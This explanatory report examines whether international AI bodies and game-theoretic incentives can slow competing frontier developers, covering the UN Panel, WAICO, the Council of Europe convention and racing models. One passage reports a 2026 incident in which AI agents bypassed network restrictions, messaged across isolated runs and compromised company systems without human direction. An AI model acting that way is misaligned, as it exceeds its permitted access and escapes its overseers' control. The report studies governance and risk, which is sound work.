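# Can multilateral AI safety bodies restrain competing frontier developers?

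## What is a multilateral AI safety body, and which ones exist?

A multilateral AI safety body is an organisation or standing arrangement that three or more governments set up to deal with the dangers of artificial intelligence. Governments have founded several since 2023. People who want a stronger one usually propose modelling it on an older institution, most often the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visit nuclear sites, or the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scientists summarise climate research. The existing AI bodies resemble the IPCC far more than the IAEA.

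Frontier developers are the few companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all American, and most of their closest competitors are Chinese. During training, a model learns from data, which for the largest models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that five governments agree that no company in their countries may use more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to train a single model. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, performs 10²⁰ operations a second in total, so it would reach the limit in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days.

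Monitoring means gathering information on what a party does, with or without its help. The five governments could ask the company for its records or check how much electricity the data centre draws. Suppose the power figures show 232 days of work at full speed. The company may have trained one model at twice the limit or two models exactly at the limit, and electricity use would be the same. Verification is monitoring good enough to show whether a party is keeping an agreed limit. Here it would require a record of which computations the chips performed that the company could not alter afterwards.

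A rule or body constrains a party when it causes that party to act differently than it otherwise would have. An agreement that caps training runs at 10²⁷ operations constrains a company that had planned a run of 3 × 10²⁷, but not one that never meant to exceed 8 × 10²⁶. Both companies comply, and verifying compliance does not show which one changed its plans, so a record of full compliance is weak evidence that a rule changes behavior.

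### The powers a body can hold

A multilateral AI safety body can have five main powers, described here from weakest to strongest. The first is to assess the science. Experts publish a judgment on what researchers know about models trained with more than 10²⁷ operations, and governments are free to use or ignore it. The second is to set standards that define compliance, for example whether the operation count includes the later rounds of training that turn a raw model into a product. The third is to receive reports from companies or governments, though the body learns only what they tell it. The fourth is to inspect data centres with its own staff or instruments and compare the findings with the reports, at which point monitoring can start to become verification. The fifth is to impose penalties for breaches, such as fines or exclusion from a market.

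A body can hold one of these powers without the weaker ones. These powers are also separate from legal force. A treaty may bind every government that joins it but give its governing committee little more than a right to meet and comment, while a voluntary scheme may collect detailed reports from companies.

### The two United Nations bodies

The UN General Assembly's resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, adopted on 26 August 2025, created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both are limited to non-military matters.

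The Panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms and speak for themselves, not for their employers or governments. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and all must declare their conflicts of interest. The Inquirer reported that the UN picked them from more than 2,600 candidates. They mainly produce an annual report that synthesises existing research and is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and they add shorter thematic briefs when the Panel sees a need. UN News (2026) described the role as "scientific rather than regulatory". Within that role the Panel is quite independent, because the UN has no right to review or approve its findings. By contrast, governments review the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line before publication.

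The United States objected to the Panel, although the resolution transfers no authority over AI to anyone. A Trump administration representative told the UN that "we will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence.

The first thematic brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* (21 September 2026), shows roughly how far assessment alone can go. It covers an incident at OpenAI between May and July 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) bypassed network restrictions during cybersecurity training and evaluations. They also exchanged messages across runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and compromised parts of the systems of both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human directed the individual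 steps. According to its summary page, the brief draws on disclosures by the two companies, an investigation by the independent AI evaluator METR, and wider research. The Panel could not compel either company to disclose more. Its members pointed out that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern, which is a good argument for a body with the power to receive reports. They did not recommend creating one, but reviewed practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options.

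Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, objected that the Panel had presented a company's failure of oversight as a technical fault in a model. In their view, the ordinary questions are who built and deployed the system, what incentives that company had to secure it, and what it owes for the damage. The Panel did address part of this complaint. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), named neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, and the brief discusses civil liability, though with doubts about how to prove causation and about losses too large for one firm to cover. The rest of the complaint is harder to dismiss. A body that can only describe has its influence through the cases it picks and how it describes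 them, and an official who sees the incident as a model training problem will look for a fix in model training.

The Global Dialogue has none of the five powers. It is an annual meeting of up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York, where governments and other interested parties discuss AI and the Panel presents its report. Two co-chairs then write a summary. The first session was due on 6 and 7 July 2026 in Geneva and the second in May 2027 in New York, according to beSpacific's *UN*, a notice that reproduces the UN's announcement. The co-chairs of the second session must also seek "common understandings" among governments on priorities for international AI governance. These would feed into a UN review of its digital policies, in which the General Assembly may also reconsider the terms of both the Panel and the Dialogue. The UN's existing resources and voluntary donations fund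 both, and the resolution invites the private sector to donate.

### Government institutes and the OECD questionnaire

A second group of arrangements grew out of summits. Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, and several governments then set up public institutes to study and test advanced models. In November 2024, nine countries, including the United States, Britain and Japan, and the European Union formed an international network of these institutes. China was not a founding member. The institutes use the network to compare testing methods and run joint exercises, so its work is assessment, with some groundwork for standards. The network gives no institute the right to enter a company, so an institute that wants to examine an unreleased model needs either the developer's consent or legal authority in its own country.

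Political support for the AI summits and safety institutes has also wavered. In *Architecture Without an Architect*, a review essay, the Singapore law professor Chesterman (2026) notes that the British and American institutes both changed their names within two years of the Bletchley summit. The 2025 summit replaced "AI Safety" with "AI Action" in its name, and many attendees thought it was more like a trade show than a forum on managing the technology.

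The other arrangement asks companies to report on themselves. In 2023 the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, agreed a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that mostly produces research and policy standards, opened a reporting framework for the code in February 2025. Companies that choose to take part fill in a questionnaire on how they identify and handle risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. Under the invented limit on training, the OECD would learn only what a company chose to report about its largest run.

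The questionnaire is unusual because it is addressed to companies, while most international documents on AI are addressed to governments. Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026), in *What Does AI Success Look Like*, examined 13 documents from the EU, the OECD, the G20, UNESCO, the UN and the Council of Europe. The OECD's own Recommendation on AI, which its 38 members and eight other countries support, is addressed to governments and is not legally binding. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which 193 countries have accepted, is also addressed to governments and not legally binding, and it offers companies only "ethical guidance".

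### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states that is separate from the European Union, has written a legally binding treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature on 5 September 2024. In June 2026 the Council of Europe (2026) called it the first such international treaty meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It was not drafted to limit how powerful a model may be.

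The convention is not yet in force. Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, in a copy from 23 October 2026, lists 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, and one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May 2026. Signatories have expressed support but are not bound by the treaty until they ratify it. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three by member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so at least four more parties have to ratify, three of them member states.

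A signature still has some effect. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article from a Hungarian business news site, explains that under the law of treaties a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat a treaty's purpose. It also reports that the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law". The convention is a treaty in form, but for now it works mainly as a signal, giving governments a reputation for supporting AI rules before they have changed any of their own. Once it is in force, a Conference of the Parties will interpret it and follow how governments carry it out, which could build shared expectations over time. The Conference would not be a court and could not impose sanctions.

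Governments that join the treaty must address the risks from private use of AI, but each chooses how. The EU has declared that it will do so through its own AI Act. When it signed, Norway declared that it would apply the treaty's main obligations directly to private actors, while Ukraine promised "other appropriate measures". A company's duties under the treaty would therefore depend on which government it was dealing with.

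### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and governments signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records the signing and describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation. Caixin Global (2026) places it outside the UN system and names Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia among its 29 founding members. Eight more countries joined soon afterwards, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), which describes the members as mainly from Asia, Africa and Latin America, with some from Europe. The United States has not joined.

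It is much less clear what WAICO will be able to do. *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, gives its aim as beneficial, safe and fair AI and mentions no powers over companies. The speeches in Shanghai focused on the Global South and on narrowing the gap in AI development between countries. In August the organisation was still settling its leadership and governance. China is the home state (the government whose law a company mainly answers to) of many frontier or near-frontier developers, so WAICO would matter a good deal if it carried out inspections, but nothing its founders have announced suggests it will.

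### Who can join, and where companies stand

Governments join these bodies, as do organisations that governments have formed, such as the EU. Companies generally cannot. They have no standing to sign treaties and instead answer to the laws of the countries where they do business, most of all their home state. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Shanghai conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" and that every nation needs a seat at the table.

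Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the seven G7 members had joined all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while about a hundred states had joined none. The Panel, the Dialogue and WAICO are partly a response to complaints about this unequal membership.

Companies can take part in other ways without taking on any obligations. Their employees can sit on the UN Panel as individuals. One member, Joelle Barral, is an executive at Google DeepMind (The Straits Times, *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*, 2026). Companies can also speak at the Global Dialogue as stakeholders, give money to it, and answer the OECD's questionnaire.

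The clearest statement of their position is in the Global Digital Compact, the agreement on digital policy that UN member states adopted in September 2024. Chesterman compares two of its paragraphs. In one, governments commit themselves to making their legislation on digital technologies "compliant with obligations under international law, including international human rights law". In the other, they "call on" technology companies and developers to respect international human rights and principles. The second verb is weaker because governments adopted the compact, and they can promise to change their own laws but cannot make promises on behalf of a company such as OpenAI.

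International limits therefore normally reach companies through national law. Governments agree on a limit, each writes it into its own law, and a national regulator applies that law to the firms within its reach. If a company's home state never joins, or joins and passes no law, the company may carry on as before. This would matter less if governments built the models themselves, as they once built nuclear weapons. But Chesterman notes in *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) that industry released all but three of the dozens of significant AI models that Stanford University's AI Index counted for 2022. He argues that states still control markets and strategic inputs, and that the companies are subject to their laws. But a few firms now decide what to build, how fast and with what safeguards, and the governments with leverage over those firms may have little incentive to use it for a common end.

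### Whether any of them can inspect or penalise a developer

| Body | Status in late 2026 | Powers it holds | Can it inspect or penalise a developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Scientific Panel on AI | At work; first thematic brief in September 2026 | Assesses the science | No |
| UN Global Dialogue | Annual meeting, begun in 2026 | None of the five; a forum for discussion | No |
| Network of government AI institutes | Founded November 2024 | Joint assessment; groundwork for standards | No, on its founding terms |
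| OECD reporting framework | Opened February 2025 | Receives voluntary reports from companies | No, on the terms of its launch |
| Council of Europe convention | Not in force as of late October | Would set principles for governments and follow how they apply them | No, even once in force |
| WAICO | Agreement signed July 2026; governance unsettled in August | Not yet clear | No such power announced |

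None of the six is known to hold either of the two strongest powers over a frontier developer. This is most certain for the two UN bodies, whose whole mandate fits into a four-page resolution, and least certain for WAICO, whose rules may still change. The European Union meets the definition of a multilateral body because governments founded it, but it is a special case because its regulations, including the AI Act, directly bind companies in its market, as Golpayegani and colleagues explain. However, the United States and China, home to most frontier developers, are not members.

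In September 2026, Finland and Norway launched a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which asks UN members to explore an institution able to "enable verification" (Asianet Newsable, 2026).

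## Why would rival developers need an outside body to slow down?

A frontier developer can slow down whenever it likes. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four largest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours on 12 September 2026. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, explained that the companies' proposals depended on rivals doing the same and, to some extent, on government regulation. Competition had driven much of the progress, and the White House did not want to lose its lead over China. Anthropic and OpenAI were also planning to sell shares to the public, although OpenAI had postponed its offering for the year.

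In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" (quoted in Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026).

Statements like these are easy to make, and a company that meant to keep racing might well say the same. Some companies have also delayed training, though only for weeks at a time. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed the first large stage of training for a new model by at least six weeks, after similar delays at OpenAI (The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

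The companies face a collective action problem. Each may prefer that all of them slow down rather than all race, but each does better still by racing while the others wait. One reason is that a company that races keeps the whole commercial gain from arriving first, while the added danger falls on all of them. If one of three firms speeds up and so raises the chance of a disaster that would ruin all three, it counts only its own loss, a third of the industry's.

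In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) builds both effects into a model of three labs during the period when AI takes over AI research. The labs get through that period in 18 months if they race and in 69 months under a rule that binds all of them. Neither number is a forecast. Gan took the 18 months, and a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

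Gan also compares the two effects. Removing the contest for first place closes over 90 per cent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, or 69 per cent if the risk at full speed is 25 per cent. These shares fall to 65 and 44 per cent when Gan averages over the order in which the two effects are removed. So a body that only persuaded each firm to take the danger to the others seriously would leave much of the incentive to race in place. One firm's restraint does not solve the problem either, because in Gan's model its rivals slow down only part of the way.

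### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative. Two firms choose each quarter whether to hold back or race, and each earns the amount shown.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Firm races | 5 | 1 |

If the firms face this choice only once, each does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It earns 5 instead of 3 if the rival slows down, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both therefore race and earn 1, although both would have earned 3 by slowing down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

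Firms that meet every quarter can do better by threatening each other. Suppose that both hold back until one of them discovers a breach, and that both then race for good. Let L be the detection lag, the number of quarters between a secret breach and its discovery. Let d be the discount factor, the value today of 1 earned next quarter. Holding back for ever is worth 3/(1 − d). A firm that breaches earns 5 for L quarters and 1 in every quarter after that, which is worth [5(1 − d^L) + d^L]/(1 − d). Holding back is worth at least as much when

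d^L ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

With a quarterly discount factor of d = 0.9, holding back is worth 30 to a developer. A breach is worth 28.7 if it stays secret for six quarters and 30.9 if it stays secret for seven. Developers therefore do better by holding back as long as breaches are detected within six quarters.

The longest workable lag depends heavily on how long the firms expect the contest to last. Suppose the contest has a one-in-five chance of ending each quarter, perhaps because somebody has won it, and all payoffs end with it. The effective discount factor then falls to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the longest workable lag falls to two quarters, because a developer that expects the race to finish soon has little reason to fear a later punishment.

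More firms also make restraint harder. If four firms share the same totals, each earns 1.5 when all hold back and 0.5 when all race, while a firm that races alone still earns 5. The condition becomes d^L ≥ (5 − 1.5)/(5 − 0.5) = 0.78. With d = 0.9, the lag can be at most two quarters, because 0.9² is 0.81 and 0.9³ is 0.73. Gan's model gives the same result for a different reason. As the number of labs grows, each one takes into account a smaller share of the danger it creates, so it has a stronger incentive to race.

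Carrying out the threat in this example would hurt the cheated firm as well as the cheat. Both would therefore gain by restoring the agreement after a breach, and a firm that expects this has less to fear from cheating. A false alarm would also set off a permanent race between two firms that had both kept the agreement.

### Two firms and a shared risk of disaster

The worked example leaves out the risk of disaster, which is the reason to slow down at all. Fudenberg and Koh make that risk central to their model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (September 2026). They study when two firms that care only about profit would keep development to a safe pace without government involvement.

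Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. A firm's capability is the total distance it has covered, and the capability frontier is the capability of the leading firm. The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and public institutions can cope with. It advances at a constant rate g, between 0 and 1, so a firm at full speed always advances faster than the threshold.

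Disaster can strike only while the frontier is above the threshold. The rate at which it strikes, called the hazard, stays constant or rises as the frontier moves further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm crossed the threshold. Until then, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms gain when they advance together, but each gains more by advancing alone. Firms discount future profits at rate r.

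Now start both firms level with each other and exactly on the threshold. If both pace, meaning that they move along the threshold at speed g, they run no risk and their profits grow at rate g(α − β). For each unit of current profit, the whole future is worth

1/(r − g(α − β)).

If both race, their profits grow faster, at rate α − β, but they may lose everything at hazard λ. The future is then worth

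1/(r − (α − β) + λ).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β), where λ is the danger the two firms accept by racing together and the right-hand side is the extra profit growth they get from it. Because the hazard can rise as the firms move away from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would give racing the same value as the changing hazard does.

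One numerical example sets α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and r = 3, with an effective hazard of 0.9. The cutoff is 0.5, so both firms should prefer pacing, which is in fact worth 0.40 to each, compared with 0.345 for racing.

### Why preferring to pace is not enough

In an equilibrium, no firm can gain by changing only its own strategy. Fudenberg and Koh focus on strategies that depend only on the current positions of the two firms and the threshold, and find three cases.

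| Effective hazard | In the example | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing; lasting joint pacing cannot be |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing; racing at all times cannot be |

When the hazard is low, a firm that races from the threshold gets at least the racing payoff whatever its rival does, because the rival cannot move any faster. If that payoff is larger than the pacing payoff, neither firm will agree to pace for long.

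The upper cutoff concerns a firm whose rival never slows down. If a firm with a lead drops from full speed to g, it gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α. It loses more than it would if both firms slowed down together, because the rival's advance keeps reducing its profits. Slowing down alone is worthwhile only when the hazard is high, and racing at all times is then no longer an equilibrium.

An outside body could matter most in the middle range, where both firms prefer pacing but each will rationally race if it expects the other to. In the example with a hazard of 0.9, a firm with a small lead can wait at the threshold until its rival catches up and only then resume racing. If the rival never slows down, waiting is worth 0.340 to the leader, slightly less than the 0.345 from continuing to race.

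Two firms may both do better if both pace than if both race, but neither can choose either outcome by itself. Pacing is an equilibrium if neither firm would break away while the other paces. In this model, both conditions begin to hold at the same cutoff, (1 − g)(α − β), but only because each firm sees its rival's moves at once. If one firm breaks away, the other can race too, so the two stay roughly level and the firm that broke away ends up with the smaller racing payoff.

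Pacing in the model also requires the leader to wait while the laggard races to catch up, so the leader gives up its lead. A company whose value depends on being first would be hard to persuade to do that. Two firms that are level but far above the threshold keep racing, because waiting for safety research to catch up would take too long and expose them to danger in the meantime. Faster safety research and more patient firms both widen the range in which pacing can hold. Still, when the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety research moves almost as fast as the firms.

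Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' own lost profits as the cost of disaster. Firms that also cared about the harm to everyone else could sustain pacing more easily.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion about a race in which the winner takes nearly everything. In a simplified version, whoever deploys first has an even chance of a prize worth 10 and an even chance of a disaster that causes every player a loss of D. Going first is worth 5 − 0.5D. Coming second is worth −0.5D, because the disaster also harms the loser. The difference is 5 whether D is 1 or 1,000, so a worse disaster does nothing to discourage the race.

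Tan also reports that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) found stable cooperation when the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first. Their players decide before the race begins, while Tan's are already racing and assume the rival will accelerate. The disagreement is therefore about whether one player's restraint changes what the other does. The danger affects a firm's choice only if it does, because only then can the firm reduce the danger by holding back. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that rivals do respond. It sets out the payoffs that make racing look like the best choice, then objects that racing makes opponents more likely to race too.

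Tan assumes that second place is worth almost nothing. This fits the current market badly, because several companies a few months apart all sell their models. The assumption may fit better if one company nears a decisive lead, which is also when restraint would matter most.

### What rivals cannot see

A company can study its rivals' released products, but not the models they use only internally. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag L between developing a capability and deploying it, and the rival learns of the capability only at deployment. A firm that secretly races during the lag builds a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival can respond. It keeps that lead even if the rival then races at full speed, because both are then moving equally fast.

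Hidden progress makes no difference when the hazard is below the lower cutoff, where firms will not pace at any lag, or above the upper cutoff, where they can pace at every lag. Between the cutoffs, if the hazard never reaches the upper one, pacing is an equilibrium only up to a certain lag.

Under their formula, the longest workable lag can change sharply with the hazard. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the example's other numbers unchanged, it is about 0.61 units of the model's time, by the end of which discounting has cut the value of a profit by 84 per cent. At 0.6 it is about 0.09 units, and the cut is only 23 per cent. Both firms still prefer pacing at 0.6, but only narrowly (0.40 against 0.385), so a small secret gain is enough to tempt one of them. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models secret breaches of agreements between countries, where the time to respond shrinks as computing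 power grows.

In their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study firms that can stop only permanently and that learn of a rival's stop after a random delay. If that news travels too slowly, racing forever can be an equilibrium, which makes disaster certain. They also vary trust, meaning a firm's belief that its rival is rational rather than a type that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When it is intermediate, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both equilibria. When it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

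Faster news does not always help, however, because a firm that will quickly learn of its rival's stop risks less by waiting for the rival to go first. At intermediate trust, a modest improvement in transparency can therefore eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop immediately, and only a much larger improvement restores it. This result is a reason to doubt that partial monitoring is always better than none, although it comes from a stylised model in which nobody can resume after stopping.

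### How people play a race game

These models assume that firms calculate perfectly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested a similar problem on people. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished, and matched them in pairs. Each participant played a company in a technology race, and in every round both players chose simultaneously between Safe and Unsafe development.

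A Safe choice moved the player forward by 1 step and an Unsafe choice by 1.5. Two Safe players earned 1 point each for the round, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If the choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, for an average of nine. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them.

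A player's risk of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which they chose Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. Only players who won or tied for first place could suffer the setback, which wiped out all their earnings from the race.

The payoffs create a collective action problem in the two riskier groups. Over nine rounds, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 points each. Two who always choose Unsafe earn 68 each before accounting for the risk of a setback, which lowers their expected payoff to 27 when the maximum risk is 60 per cent and about 7 when it is 90 per cent. At 10 per cent their expected payoff is 61, so mutual restraint has no advantage. The temptation to cheat a little is very strong because, against a rival who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe choice in nine rounds wins the whole prize, at a setback risk of under 7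 per cent when the maximum is 60.

From the second round onwards, players chose Unsafe 64.0 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, 55.8 per cent when it was 60 per cent, and 56.4 per cent when it was 90 per cent. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, but they found no difference. A separate test of each person's taste for gambling did not predict Unsafe choices.

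The opponent's last move predicted behaviour much better. If the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high. This analysis was exploratory. In a model specified in advance, which allows some pairs to be more Unsafe overall than others, the link was weaker and just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The evidence that falling behind drives Unsafe play, the effect in the paper's title, is also weaker than the title suggests, because its significance depends on whether the analysis accounts for a player's first move.

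Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, rebuilt the game in August 2026 to test language models as players, using human results as a benchmark. People chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time in the first five rounds, and winners did so 16 percentage points more often than losers. The researchers classed 39 per cent of participants as cautious starters and 50 per cent as aggressive starters who tended to match their opponent's choices, though the boundaries between these types are blurry. The language models ranged from 17 to 83 per cent Unsafe over the same five rounds. Only language models played the versions with three to five companies, so the study provides no human evidence on larger races.

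After every round, players could see their opponent's last move, position and accumulated risk, which is far more than real developers know about one another, yet they still chose Unsafe more than half the time. They could not talk, make agreements or call on an outside authority. The experiment therefore suggests that information alone may not produce restraint, but it cannot show that an institution would. An important difference from the AI case is that a setback hurt only the player who suffered it.

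### What an outside body could supply

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators embedded inside companies, such as METR, could shorten the lag between internal progress and its discovery. An outside body could also examine the confidential work of several companies and tell each of them only whether the others were keeping to the limit, which rivals cannot easily do for each other. Better information would make the most difference in the middle range of the model, where firms already prefer pacing but fear being cheated.

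The two firms in the model always agree on the safety threshold, but real developers have no agreed number. If one company considers training runs above 10²⁷ operations too dangerous and another sets the limit at 3 × 10²⁷, the second can keep its own promise while the first sees a breach and starts racing. A body that assessed the science and set one standard would remove this cause of accidental races.

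The standard would have to cover the pace of development, not only the quality of safety work. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan's model predicts that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from speeding up. The audits could still make development less dangerous.

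When rival developers could end up either all racing or all slowing down, each needs assurance that the others will slow down at the same time. An outside body could provide it by setting a common date and confirming that everyone had met it. The body would not necessarily need to punish anyone, because firms that expect one another to slow down have no reason to race ahead.

Assurance fails when the danger to the firms themselves is too low or breaches take too long to detect, and a body would then have to change the payoffs. In the two-firm worked example with d = 0.9, a breach that goes undetected for eight quarters is worth 32.8, against 30 for restraint. A fine of 6.5 on discovery, a little more than two quarters' earnings under restraint, would make restraint the better choice again.

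Rival developers could slow down without an outside body if there were few of them, each could quickly see the others' internal progress, and they cared about profits well beyond the next few quarters. They would also slow down if the hazard were above the upper cutoff and they recognised the danger. Gan describes another route, in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, each would bear all the danger its research added, and they would slow to the coordinated pace on their own. But real open releases come late, leave much out, and also reach foreign rivals.

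The frontier in late 2026 meets few of these conditions. Several companies are closely matched, much of their progress is internal, and competition law may limit what rivals can agree among themselves. So far, this supports an outside body of some kind, but not necessarily a multilateral one. A national regulator could provide information, set a threshold and impose penalties for every firm in its jurisdiction, and in the United States that would cover most of the American companies' closest rivals. It could not do the same for developers in China, whose progress would still give American firms a reason to race.

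## Do international institutions restrain the states that join them?

A multilateral body normally reaches developers through their governments, so its value depends on whether governments keep rules they would sometimes prefer to break. Scholars of international relations have debated this for decades, mostly with evidence from trade, money, arms and pollution. They use "institution" to mean both the rules that states agree among themselves and the organisations that administer those rules.

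### Power or rules

Realist scholars doubt that international institutions restrain states. Mearsheimer (1994) concludes in *The False Promise of International Institutions* that institutions have "minimal influence on state behavior".

The realist argument starts from a world in which no authority stands above states. Each state has some power to hurt the others, and none can be certain what the others intend. A state that wants to survive therefore relies on its own strength and tries to have more of it than its rivals. This limits cooperation in two ways. A partner may cheat, or it may keep the agreement and gain more from it. Suppose a pact makes one country 3 units stronger and its rival 5 units stronger. The first country will sign if it cares only about its own gain, but will refuse if it fears its rival. A government that saw AI this way would reject a joint slowdown that let the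 other side catch up, even if the slowdown made both countries safer.

Mearsheimer argues that the strongest states set up institutions and write their rules to keep or increase their share of power, so the rules reflect the distribution of power and have little effect of their own. He accepts that NATO helped prevent a third world war, but he regards it as an American tool for managing the Soviet threat and credits the peace to the balance of power between the two superpowers.

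*The Promise of Institutionalist Theory* (Keohane and Martin, 1995) replied for the institutionalists. It also assumes that states are self-interested, that no higher authority enforces agreements, and that states cooperate only when they have common interests. But states with common interests can still fail to cooperate, and institutions help by providing information, making promises more credible and linking one issue to another. During the Falklands War, Britain needed other members of the European Community to join its sanctions against Argentina. Martin found that linking the sanctions to contributions to the Community's budget helped most, and this link could not have existed without the Community. The United States withheld its support until war broke out, and Japan took only minor steps after that.

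Institutions can also help states choose among several workable agreements. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms could settle on either racing or pacing under some conditions. Governments often face similar situations and disagree about which outcome is best, and a published rule gives them one to converge on.

Keohane and Martin cite the political scientist Duncan Snidal, who showed that unequal gains rarely block cooperation when the benefits are large or more than two states take part. This finding is less reassuring for frontier AI, where two states lead the field, although the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe might be large enough for them to cooperate.

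Keohane and Martin also ask why governments would spend money and prestige on institutions that change nothing. Mearsheimer had forecast in 1990 that NATO and the European Community would weaken without a Soviet threat, and five years later both were expanding. Their expansion is stronger evidence against his forecast than for the influence of institutions in general, since governments may value an organisation for appearances. But the two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Keohane and Martin argue that an institution makes a difference once power and interests are held constant, not that it can prevail whatever the great powers want. They admit that this is hard to test, because the interests that lead governments to create institutions also shape how those governments behave.

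### Why governments mostly keep their word

One test of restraint is whether states obey the treaties they sign, but Chayes and Chayes (1993) warn in *On Compliance* that nobody can measure the overall rate. Iraq, for example, invaded Iran and Kuwait but not Turkey, Jordan or Saudi Arabia, and there is no obvious way to score that record. Chayes and Chayes therefore treat a general tendency to comply as a working assumption and give three reasons for it. Governments don't have time to reassess the advantages and disadvantages of every commitment, so officials follow the existing rule. Governments also negotiate treaties to suit their interests, which they sometimes discover during the negotiation. Finally, most officials think the law obliges them to comply.

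Chayes and Chayes believe that governments seldom break treaties on purpose. More often they fall short because the wording is unclear, they lack the means to do what they promised, or the change takes longer than the treaty allowed. A government that promises to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30 per cent must change how power companies and drivers behave, which takes laws, regulators and technical skill. Any government that agreed to limit AI training runs would need similar capacity.

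Unclear wording can also invite abuse. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed certain radars only on the edge of a country's territory. The Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometres from its border, arguably within the rule, and the United States did not react. The Soviet Union then built another at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. Some observers thought the American silence had encouraged the Soviets to build it.

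If most breaches are honest failures, punishment is the wrong remedy. Chayes and Chayes and like-minded scholars, whom their critics call the managerial school, recommend clearer rules, help for weak governments, better ways to settle disputes, and more transparency. Transparency can deter cheating even without sanctions, because a government that expects to be caught expects to gain less from cheating.

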